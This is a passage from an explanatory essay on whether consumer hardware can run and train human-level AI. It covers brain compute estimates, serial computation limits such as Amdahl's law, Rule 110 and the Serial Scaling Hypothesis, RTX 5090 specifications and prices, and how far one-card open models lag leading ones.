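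Carl Shulman, another researcher, has a different explanation for the gap. Perhaps a brain with so many synapses would learn best from millions of years of experience, but people die long before that. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a network with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. Someone who heard three tokens a second would take about 20 million years to hear them all. Byrnes thinks this explains at most part of the gap. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for the calculation to apply, and he points out that people's skills often level off after much less practice.

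Cannell's explanation is that the brain does more computing on each piece of data so that it can learn from less data. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP in learning, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, but learn from nearly a thousand times less language. Developers have plenty of text but little fast memory, so they train smaller networks on more text.

The ratio of 20 also leaves out evolution, which supplied the brain's starting point. Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, but even a short description can take an enormous search to find. Researchers might find an equivalent by reasoning and experiment, which could take far less computing than evolution did. Nobody knows how much less, setting aside the claim that such learning is provably intractable.

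A program needs to be trained only once, however much computing that takes. Moravec expected large computers to educate a program slowly at the factory, and then every robot could get a copy. Byrnes thinks that even a ratio of training compute to running compute of several hundred million wouldn't keep such systems rare for long, because somebody would eventually leak the trained weights.

### What results from 2025 and 2026 bear on

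Progress in AI since Byrnes wrote supports his assumption that later versions of a system need much less computing than the first, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell steeply each year. This progress is little evidence about how many operations the brain performs, which is a question for neuroscience.

The strongest models have gained new abilities through large training runs and long chains of reasoning in data centres. On the ARC puzzles, they overtook the small specialised networks that run on a few graphics cards. That fits Byrnes's main doubt, that researchers will use scale to make up for a missing principle. It doesn't refute his estimate, which is about what people can do several years after they first build human-level AI.

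Judging by language models, memory also seems to be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token and generated 20 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk, would need about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can in theory do twice that. But at one byte per parameter, the model would take up a terabyte, about 40 times the card's memory, and reading all of it for each token would require 20 times the card's bandwidth. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less bandwidth but just as much memory.

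The closest evidence on training comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, which show that the best models can learn from little new experience. But these models had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this doesn't show that 20 years' worth of experience would be enough to train one from scratch.

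## Tasks that parallel hardware cannot speed up

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second, but a graphics card reaches its rate by doing many operations at once. An RTX 4090 has about 16,000 small cores, each running at about 2.5 billion cycles a second. If every operation in a task needs the result of the one before, only one core can work at a time, and the card is slower than an ordinary desktop processor.

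We can therefore measure a task's computation in two ways. Its work is the total number of operations, and its span is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. With 512 processors, we can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds, so the span is 10. But if we apply the hash function SHA-256 to a file, then to the result, and so on until we have applied it 1,024 times, extra processors don't help, because nobody knows how to get the last output without computing all the earlier ones.

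Brute force usually involves enormous work but a short span, meaning that its longest chain of dependent steps is short. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no unknowns takes about 10^30 checks. No check depends on another, so they could all run at once on 10^30 processors.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a program limits what parallel hardware can do for it. If a fraction *s* of the running time on one processor is serial, *p* processors speed the program up by a factor of

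$\dfrac{1}{s + (1-s)/p}$

Suppose a program takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5% of that time is serial.

| Processors | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 |

This program can run at most 20 times faster, however many processors it uses. Going from 100 processors to 200 saves less than half an hour, while halving the serial part saves two and a half hours.

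John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with bigger computers take on bigger tasks. Suppose the parallel part grows until it keeps 100 processors busy for 95 hours, while the serial part still takes 5 hours. One processor would need 9,505 hours for the same job, so the speed-up is about 95. But the serial part often grows too. Halving the grid spacing in a weather simulation takes eight times as much work and doubles the number of time steps, which must run in order. Four times as many processors can keep each step as short as before, but the finer forecast still takes twice as long.

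Amdahl's law applies to one program, and another program for the same task may have a smaller serial part. Showing that a task is inherently serial requires showing that every program for it has a large serial part.

### Rule 110

Rule 110 is a simple process for which nobody knows a shortcut. It acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell that is 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell that is 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and otherwise stays 1. As *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains, the name comes from listing the new values for the eight possible neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000. This gives 01101110, the binary form of 110. Starting from a single 1, the rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, each reaching one cell further to the left.

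Finding the value of one cell after *t* steps takes about *t*^2 updates if we simulate every step. The updates within a row can run in parallel, so the simulation takes *t* rounds. For a million steps, it takes about 10^12 updates in a million rounds.

Some similar rules allow far fewer rounds. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Two steps have the same effect as applying the rule once to the cells two places away, four steps to the cells four places away, and so on, doubling each time. A program can compute a million steps in at most 20 such jumps.

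Computer scientists use the class TC, also called NC, for problems that many processors can solve in very few rounds. A problem is in TC if a circuit of logic gates can solve it for inputs of *n* bits, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* and the number of layers no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. For a million bits, log₂ *n* is about 20, so the circuit might have 20 layers, or 20² = 400. Every problem in TC is also in P, because one processor can work through the gates in turn.

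A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is computing the output of a given circuit. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* notes that a fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P.

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Matthew Cook had already shown that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, but the known method could take exponentially many steps, so a shortcut for Rule 110 would have helped little with other problems. Neary and Woods showed that the number of steps need only grow as a fixed power of the program's running time.

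This still doesn't prove that Rule 110 is inherently serial, because nobody has proved that TC and P are different. If they were the same, no problem in P would be inherently serial in this sense. Moore and Nordahl say in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* that TC = P would surprise computer scientists almost as much as P = NP.

Even if the conjecture is true, parallel hardware may help a great deal. Moore and Nordahl studied a gas of particles that move around a grid and turn 90 degrees when they collide head-on. They built logic circuits out of the collisions, with a particle's presence meaning "true" and its absence "false", so predicting the gas is P-complete. A stronger conjecture implies that predicting *t* steps takes at least about √*t* rounds. That bound wouldn't rule out predicting a million steps in about a thousand rounds, which is far too many rounds for TC but would greatly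 speed up a simulation. Moore and Nordahl suspect that no such speedup is possible, but they couldn't prove it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. They hypothesize that for many important tasks, such as reasoning, making decisions and modelling physical systems, more parallel computing isn't enough and progress requires more sequential steps. They compare many easy sudokus, in which people can fill in the blanks independently, with a single hard one that takes the same total work but whose blanks depend on each other.

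Liu and colleagues base their argument about many-body mechanics on a computer that Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described in 1982, made of billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls. A general method for predicting where moving bodies end up would also predict the output of any program, so Liu and colleagues conclude that such a method has to work step by step. They extend this to video, where a model that hasn't tracked objects after they move out of view has to replay their collisions to predict what the camera will show next.

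But building a computer from billiard balls requires arranging them very precisely, and people often want only averages. Moore and Nordahl point out that the equation for the spread of heat is easy to solve, even though it describes the large-scale behaviour of a billiard-ball model that can carry out any computation.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about sequential decisions in an artificial game. An agent sees a logic circuit and a plain chain of gates, chooses one of the two, and then picks gates from it. If every gate it picked outputs "true", its reward is the depth of the deepest one. To choose well, it has to estimate how far a "true" signal gets through the circuit, and even estimating this roughly is P-complete. So unless TC equals P, every fast parallel decision rule earns an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible reward in some version of the game.

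They also cite an experiment with a simulated humanoid robot, in which a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. That fits the hypothesis, but eight layers is not a long chain, and deeper networks may do better for other reasons.

The claim about mathematical questions rests on comparing a school word problem to a circuit. We can write the problem as a diagram of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and following the diagram resembles working out a circuit's output. This proves little about school problems, which have only a few steps. Parallel methods can also evaluate a calculation in about log *n* rounds if it uses each intermediate result only once. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that are better evidence. On four sets of mathematics questions, models given the same number of tokens did better with one long chain of reasoning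 than with a majority vote over several shorter attempts.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer with 96 layers does 96 steps in sequence each time it runs, however long the question is. Liu and colleagues build on earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC^0, the part of TC that needs only a fixed number of layers.

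Step-by-step reasoning loosens this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Writing 32,768 tokens takes 96 × 32,768 sequential steps, or over 3 million. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of the question's length, a suitable transformer can solve any problem in P.

The limit on a single pass may matter less at practical sizes. Suppose someone shuffles five cups 32,768 times, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Computer scientists suspect that no fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length, unless the network becomes exponentially wide. But two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, so we can keep combining them in pairs and finish in 15 rounds. A 96-layer transformer has enough layers for 15 rounds, though it may not learn this method in training.

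*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) tests what networks learn in practice. In one task, a network has to work out how a program ends. Some instructions make the program skip ahead, so whether an instruction runs depends on the earlier ones. A one-layer LSTM, which reads one item at a time, handled much longer chains of instructions than transformers or Mamba, a newer design that can process a sequence in parallel. Keiblinger designed the task to force serial evaluation, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary work runs into the same limit.

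### Many steps that add little

A diffusion model may take hundreds of steps to turn noise into a picture or another answer. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these steps add almost no serial computing. The network that removes the noise has to be accurate and in TC^0, and the complexity of the answer mustn't grow with the length of the question. An earlier theorem shows that the error from using only *T* steps then shrinks roughly as 1/*T*. Some fixed number of steps therefore gives the right answer more than half the time, however long the question, and a majority vote over many runs makes the answer reliable. A fixed number of passes through such a network stays within TC^0, so any problem the model solves this way is itself in TC^0.

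The theorem applies only if the network removes noise accurately, which a network in TC^0 can't learn to do if the problem is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network doing something other than accurate noise removal could in principle carry out any computation over many steps. But extra steps seem to stop helping in practice. Liu and colleagues cite image models that level off at about 300 steps and a language model that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

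Liu and colleagues also list limitations of the hypothesis as a whole. It depends on the conjecture that TC and P are different. It concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most cases that come up, or get close enough to be useful. For problems harder than those in P, the exponential amount of work matters more than the length of the chain. The theory covers only trained models, because they could neither find nor prove comparable theorems about training.

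### Regrouping the forward algorithm

The forward algorithm for hidden Markov models computes each day's totals from those of the day before, so its span seems to equal the number of days. But each day simply multiplies the totals by a table whose entries are $a_{ij}\,b_j(o_t)$. For days 2 and 3 of the ice-cream diary, the tables and their product are

$\begin{pmatrix}0.12 & 0.20\\ 0.10 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.24 & 0.04\\ 0.20 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0688 & 0.0148\\ 0.0740 & 0.0165\end{pmatrix}$

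Rows stand for the earlier weather and columns for the later weather, with hot first. A program can compute this product before it has any values for day 1. Day 1's totals were 0.32 for hot and 0.02 for cold, so the total for a hot third day is 0.32 × 0.0688 + 0.02 × 0.0740 = 0.023496, the same as before.

With 1,024 tables, a program can multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Särkkä and García-Fernández (2019), in *Temporal Parallelization of Bayesian Smoothers*, showed how to do this for Bayesian filtering, which estimates each state from the observations so far, and smoothing, which also uses later ones. Their method covers the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. *On The Performance of Prefix-Sum Parallel Kalman Filters and Smoothers on GPUs* (2025) gives the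 rule for joining two stretches of time in smoothing as

$a_{i,j}(x,z)=\int a_i(x,y)\,a_j(y,z)\,dy$

where *y* is the state at the moment when the two stretches meet.

Regrouping takes more work because multiplying two tables for *N* states takes *N*^3 multiplications, while one forward step takes *N*^2. With ten states and a million steps, the work rises from 10^8 to about 10^9 multiplications, but the number of rounds falls from a million to about 20.

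In principle, we can regroup any process this way, because any two consecutive steps amount to a single combined step. But the combined step can be hard to store. A table with four entries is enough for two kinds of weather, but 100 cells of Rule 110 have 2^100 possible states, and nobody knows a compact way to describe many steps at once. Particle filters have a related problem. *De-Sequentialized Monte Carlo* (2022) explains that regrouping doesn't apply to them directly, because joining two stretches of time requires the kind of calculation that the particles are there to approximate. It proposes a method that merges blocks of time in a tree.

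### Solving a whole chain at once

Markov chain Monte Carlo also produces each sample from the one before. Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length*, compute long chains in parallel with Newton's method. The program draws all the random numbers first, which turns the chain into a fixed sequence of rules, $s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$. It then guesses every state at once and replaces each rule with a straight-line approximation near the guess. If $J_t$ is the slope of $f_t$ at the guessed state, pass *i* + 1 solves

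$s_t^{(i+1)} = f_t\big(s_{t-1}^{(i)}\big) + J_t\big(s_{t-1}^{(i+1)} - s_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)$

Applying two linear rules in a row is the same as applying one linear rule, so the program can combine steps in parallel and solve a chain of *T* steps in about log *T* rounds. It uses the result as its next guess and repeats. In the worst case, each pass gets only one more state right, which makes the method slower than computing the chain in order.

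In one test, the parallel method took 147 passes to produce 100,000 samples that matched those of the ordinary method. In another, on a model of credit risk, it was up to 20 or 30 times faster than the ordinary method when it ran only a few chains. With 32 chains, enough to saturate the graphics card, it was slightly slower, and it ran out of memory on the longest chains.

Newton's method shortens the time a chain takes to run but doesn't reduce the number of steps it needs to mix. A chain that practically never gets from black pictures to white ones will still be stuck. Moore and Nordahl also list the Ising model's one-flip-at-a-time dynamics among the P-complete problems, so Newton's method is unlikely to be fast for every chain.

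### Predictable and chaotic systems

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when Newton's method needs few passes. Consider the rules $s_t = s_{t-1}^2 - 0.5$ and $s_t = s_{t-1}^2 - 2$, starting from a number between −1 and 1. Under the first rule, two nearby starting points lead to states that eventually get about a quarter closer at each step. Under the second, the gap typically doubles, on average, until it is as large as the states themselves. In general, a small gap changes as

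$|s_t - s'_t| \approx e^{\lambda t}\,|s_0 - s'_0|$

The number λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is about −0.3 for the first rule and 0.7 for the second. A system is predictable if λ is negative and chaotic if it is positive.

Newton's method tests a guess by checking how closely each state follows from the one before. In a predictable system, small mismatches cause only small errors, but in a chaotic system, a guess can pass this test almost perfectly and still be wrong. If the first state is off by 10^-10 and every later state follows exactly from it, that first error is the only mismatch, yet once it has doubled about 35 times, the states bear no relation to the correct ones.

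Gonzalez and colleagues prove that for sufficiently predictable systems, the parallel time grows only as (log *T*)^2. They also tested the method on chaotic systems and on observers of those systems. An observer is a copy of the system that uses measurements to keep correcting itself, which makes it predictable. These are some of their results for 30,000 steps:

| System | λ | Passes | λ of the observer | Passes for the observer |
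|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Vallis model of El Niño | 0.58 | 30,000 | −2.48 | 3 |
| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | −3.07 | 7 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

In separate tests with neural networks on an H100 card, the parallel method was about ten times faster than the ordinary one for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

This finding applies to methods that improve a guess by reducing its flaws. Other methods can sometimes do better. For example, the chaotic rule above has a shortcut. If $s_0 = 2\cos\theta$, then $s_t = 2\cos(2^t\theta)$, because $4\cos^2\theta - 2 = 2\cos 2\theta$.

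A theorem from the 1970s by Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung, which Gonzalez and colleagues cite, rules out an exact shortcut for either rule in a program that uses only arithmetic. After $t$ steps, the answer is a polynomial in $s_0$ of degree $2^t$. One round of arithmetic can at most double the degree, so the program needs at least $t$ rounds. Newton's method avoids this limit for the predictable rule by computing a very close approximation instead of the exact answer.

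Weather is the usual example of chaos, and *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) notes that models typically forecast it accurately for only a few days. Because of this chaos, Newton's method is unlikely to speed up a physical forecast. The method might suit data assimilation better, since measurements keep correcting the estimate, as in an observer. But the full method stores a slope for every pair of numbers in the state at every time step, which is far too many for a weather model.

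### More cores or faster ones

Whether a task needs more cores or faster ones depends on its span and on how much work each step contains.

| Task | Steps in sequence | What makes it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every hypothesis | Very few | More cores, but often impossibly many |
| Simulating a machine 10,000 times | Those of one run | More cores |
| Inference in a hidden Markov model | About log *T* rounds | More cores |
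| Simulating the weather | One round per time step | More cores while each has enough boxes to update, then faster ones |
| Step-by-step reasoning by a language model | Layers × tokens | Faster cores for one answer, more cores for many answers |
| Rule 110 or repeated hashing | One per step, as far as anyone knows | Faster cores |

Since the mid-2000s, hardware has improved mainly by adding cores, while the speed of a single core has risen slowly. For tasks with very long chains, this weakens the optimist's fourth premise, that better hardware will close the remaining gaps. At five billion operations a second, a chain of 10^18 operations takes about six years, however many cores are available.

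Human thinking gives little reason to expect that most intelligence needs such chains. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s that neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face in half a second can have used only about a hundred sequential steps. At that rate of 200 steps a second, a full day of thought has about 17 million steps. A single core could do that many simple operations in a hundredth of a second. Each step in the brain involves a vast number of neurons working at once, but more cores can share that work.

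## What consumer graphics cards can and cannot close

Graphics cards have thousands of cores because games need the same calculation for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks also mostly repeat the same operations, so researchers began training them on gaming cards. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a card ran their training program up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

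In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 gaming cards in under a week. AlexNet won most researchers over to neural networks for recognising images. Given five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best competitor. Training required two cards because the network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one.

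This history is the best case for premise 4, that improvements in ordinary hardware close any remaining gap. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which the top gaming card of 2025 could in theory do in 40 minutes. But that card is only about 130 times faster than a GTX 580, while the largest training runs now use about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet's did.

### The top gaming card in 2026

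The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is still the fastest gaming card. The table compares it with its two predecessors, using Nvidia's specifications and US launch prices.

| | RTX 3090 (2020) | RTX 4090 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers | 7.1 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 936 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
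| Power | 350 W | 450 W | 575 W |
| Launch price | $1,499 | $1,599 | $1,999 |

The speeds in the first row are for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, the main work in a neural network. Special circuits do this twice as fast as the cards do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the RTX 4090's figure is double the 8.3 × 10^13 given earlier. Earlier sections used a round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a high-end GPU, which is closer to the speed of a data-centre card. Nvidia also lists 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the RTX 5090, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zero and can be skipped.

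From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, arithmetic speed nearly tripled in a little over four years, but memory grew by only a third. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster at arithmetic than the RTX 4090 and uses 28% more power, so it does no more arithmetic per watt.

The RTX 5090 now sells for far more than its launch price of $1,999. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (2026) listed the lowest price at a large US retailer as $6,599. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) listed the cheapest cards at €7,176 on 30 November, after a peak of more than €8,000. At the US price, a dollar buys about a third less arithmetic than it did with the RTX 3090 in 2020, even before adjusting for inflation.

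Demand for AI is probably a large part of the reason. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* (2026) describes a workstation card with the same chip configuration as the RTX 5090, but 84 gigabytes of memory and a list price of $17,999. It cites a Reuters report that three Chinese companies had ordered over three million of these cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia denies that it has discontinued the RTX 5090, but it earns much more by putting the chips in workstation cards. Ordinary buyers have to compete with data centres for the same chips, so the optimist can't assume that they will get each improvement in hardware at the old price.

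### A model that fits on the card

At 16 bits per parameter, a language model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, twice the card's memory. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each parameter less precisely. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 different values, so the program divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group. The model then takes up about 16 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales.

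To produce one token, the card has to read every parameter from memory once. That limits its speed to

$\dfrac{1{,}792\ \text{GB/s}}{16\ \text{GB per token}} = 112$ tokens per second

which is much faster than people read. But a model that reasons at length may write 32,768 tokens before it answers, and that takes about five minutes even at this top speed.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and the card could do that much arithmetic about 3,300 times a second. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle about 97% of the time. A company serving many customers avoids this waste by fetching each parameter once and using it in about 30 conversations. A single user can reduce the waste with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

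Long conversations slow the model down because it stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them for each new one. In a typical model of this size, these results take up about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so the 16 gigabytes left on the card can hold about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Once that space is full, the card has to read 32 gigabytes for each new token instead of 16, which halves its top speed to 56 tokens per second.

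### A model that doesn't fit

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Sixteen RTX 5090s could hold it, but they would cost over $100,000 and draw 9 kilowatts. If the memory of gaming cards keeps growing by a third every four years or so, a single card will hold 500 gigabytes in about 40 years.

The owner could instead keep the model in the computer's main memory and send it to the card piece by piece for each token. This would take 500 gigabytes of main memory, far more than most home computers can hold. The connection to the card carries about 64 gigabytes per second, so each token would take about 8 seconds, and a 200-word answer over half an hour.

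A mixture-of-experts model makes this faster. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. The card then has to receive about 16 gigabytes per token, which allows four tokens per second. That is just fast enough for conversation, but 32,768 tokens of reasoning would take over two hours.

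The memory limit on gaming cards seems partly commercial, since the 84-gigabyte workstation card uses the same chip with much more memory. Some laptops have more memory than a gaming card, but they read it more slowly. The most expensive MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 614 gigabytes per second, about a third of the RTX 5090's. It can hold a 70-billion-parameter model of about 40 gigabytes, which doesn't fit on the RTX 5090, but the model can produce at most 15 tokens per second on it.

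Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes for a human-level mind is also still about three times the RTX 5090's memory.

### How far behind is a one-card model?

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best models small enough to run on one top gaming card performed as well as the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

It used four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice questions in science, and MMLU-Pro has them in many subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests. LMArena gives models Elo ratings, like those in chess, based on which of two anonymous answers people prefer. In the table, o1 is the OpenAI model that led on most of these tests at the end of 2024.

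| Benchmark | Best one-card model, August 2025 | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 52 | 69 |
| LMArena | 1382 | 1398 | 1461 |

GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, according to Epoch's data, when guessing would get 25%. Epoch lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Two years later, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 74%, so GPT-4's level of ability didn't require a room full of hardware.

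Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch also assumed a card costing less than $2,500. With prices near $7,000, the same models are still available, but fewer people can afford the card.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on models that anyone can download, shows no update to the one-card figure through October 2026. Its data still allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on one card at 4 bits. It scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025. That implies a lag of at least ten months, though the scores could be off by several points either way.

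### The lag of open models of any size

Epoch's other well-known figure compares the best open models of any size with the best closed models. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of them are far too big for a gaming card. Kimi K2.6, one of the highest-scoring, has about a trillion parameters. Someone who reads that open models are four months behind may therefore expect too much of a home computer.

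The lag also depends on the test. Epoch found that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests with secret questions. This supports Epoch's warning about tuning. But testers often run secret questions through companies that host open models, and errors by those companies may explain part of the difference.

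Premise 4 can hold even if home computers lag behind the best data centres. If a task needs a fixed level of ability, a model that runs on one graphics card only has to reach that level, however far ahead larger models are by then. For example, one programmer who also pays for a leading model sometimes prefers a 27-billion-parameter model at home. It handles the tedious work but needs enough supervision that the programmer keeps understanding the code. The lag matters more in competitive tasks, such as defending a computer against an attacker who has a better model.

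### Better models on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, separates the effect of better models from that of better hardware by looking at the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale at five dates. Its memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while its bandwidth rose by about half. For each date, the article gives the Artificial Analysis index score of the best open model that fits in that memory and produces at least five tokens per second.

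| Date | Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 47 |

The article attributes the rise to three changes. First, mixture-of-experts models can have more parameters without running slower. Gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second, while the 70-billion-parameter models ran at 8 to 12. Second, quantisation improved. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits because most of its experts are stored at about 2 bits per parameter, while the more sensitive parts keep 8. Third, small models got much better at step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and scores 46, one point below DeepSeek V4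 Flash. It would fit on an RTX 5090, but Llama 3 70B, which scores 10, would not have.

The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That comparison doesn't mean much, because a score of 20 on an index of test results isn't twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. The scores are also for full-precision models. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more.

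The entry for March 2025 also looks wrong. Qwen 2.5 72B was still available then, with a higher score, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B came out that month. In Epoch's table, which uses an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48 points and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B scored 26. So progress was probably steadier than it appears from the article's figures. The article's main finding still holds, since the models improved enormously while the laptop barely changed.

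This is evidence for premise 2, that clever methods let inference run on little compute, but it is hardly any evidence for premise 4. It also counts only the compute used to run the models.

### Training the largest models on one card

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch puts it at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. At 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, one RTX 5090 would need

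$\dfrac{5\times 10^{26}}{2\times 10^{14}} = 2.5\times 10^{12}$ seconds

or about 79,000 years. Since training programs rarely get more than half of a chip's theoretical speed, the real figure would be at least twice as long.

A data centre shortens this by using many chips at once. Finishing in a year would take 79,000 RTX 5090s, and the cards alone would cost over $500 million. So most of this gap is a matter of money. Individual owners would find it hard to pool their cards, though, because home internet connections are far slower than the links between chips in a data centre.

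How long would it take before one card could do the job in a year? Getting from 79,000 years to one takes about 16 doublings of speed. If hardware gets faster by a factor *h* each year and better methods cut the required compute by a factor *m* each year, the wait in years is

$t = \dfrac{\ln 79{,}000}{\ln h + \ln m}$

The table gives the result for three rates of hardware progress and two rates of progress in methods. The two lower hardware rates come from the specifications of the last three top gaming cards. The rates for methods, factors of 3 and 16 a year, are two of those in the section on learning from scale.

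| Speed of the top gaming card | Hardware alone | With methods 3 times better each year | With methods 16 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 33 years | 8 years | 3.6 years |
| Doubles every 2.8 years (RTX 3090 to 5090) | 45 years | 8 years | 3.7 years |
| Doubles every 6.7 years (RTX 4090 to 5090) | 109 years | 9 years | 3.9 years |

The speed of the cards hardly affects the last two columns, because better methods matter much more than hardware in these figures. Even the slowest hardware trend may be optimistic for the next few years. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reports a rumour that the successor to the RTX 5090 won't arrive until 2028.

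The calculation assumes that all these trends continue, that the card runs at full speed and that memory isn't a problem. It also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress in training appeared only at large scale, so the last two columns are probably too low. The goal is also fixed at a model as good as Grok 4 was in 2025. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since AlexNet, and if that continues, the models a single card can train will fall further behind the best model of the day.

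Progress is even slower for tasks that take exponential time, because 16 doublings of speed let an enumeration cover only 16 more yes-or-no unknowns. A long serial chain doesn't benefit from a card's extra cores.

### What one card can train

In a year at full speed, an RTX 5090 can do about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 145 billion tokens, which is roughly Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the same card would take about 50 years.

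Memory runs out first, however. Running a model requires only its parameters, but the usual training method also stores the direction in which each parameter should change, two running averages of past changes and often a more precise copy of the parameter. Training therefore takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters.

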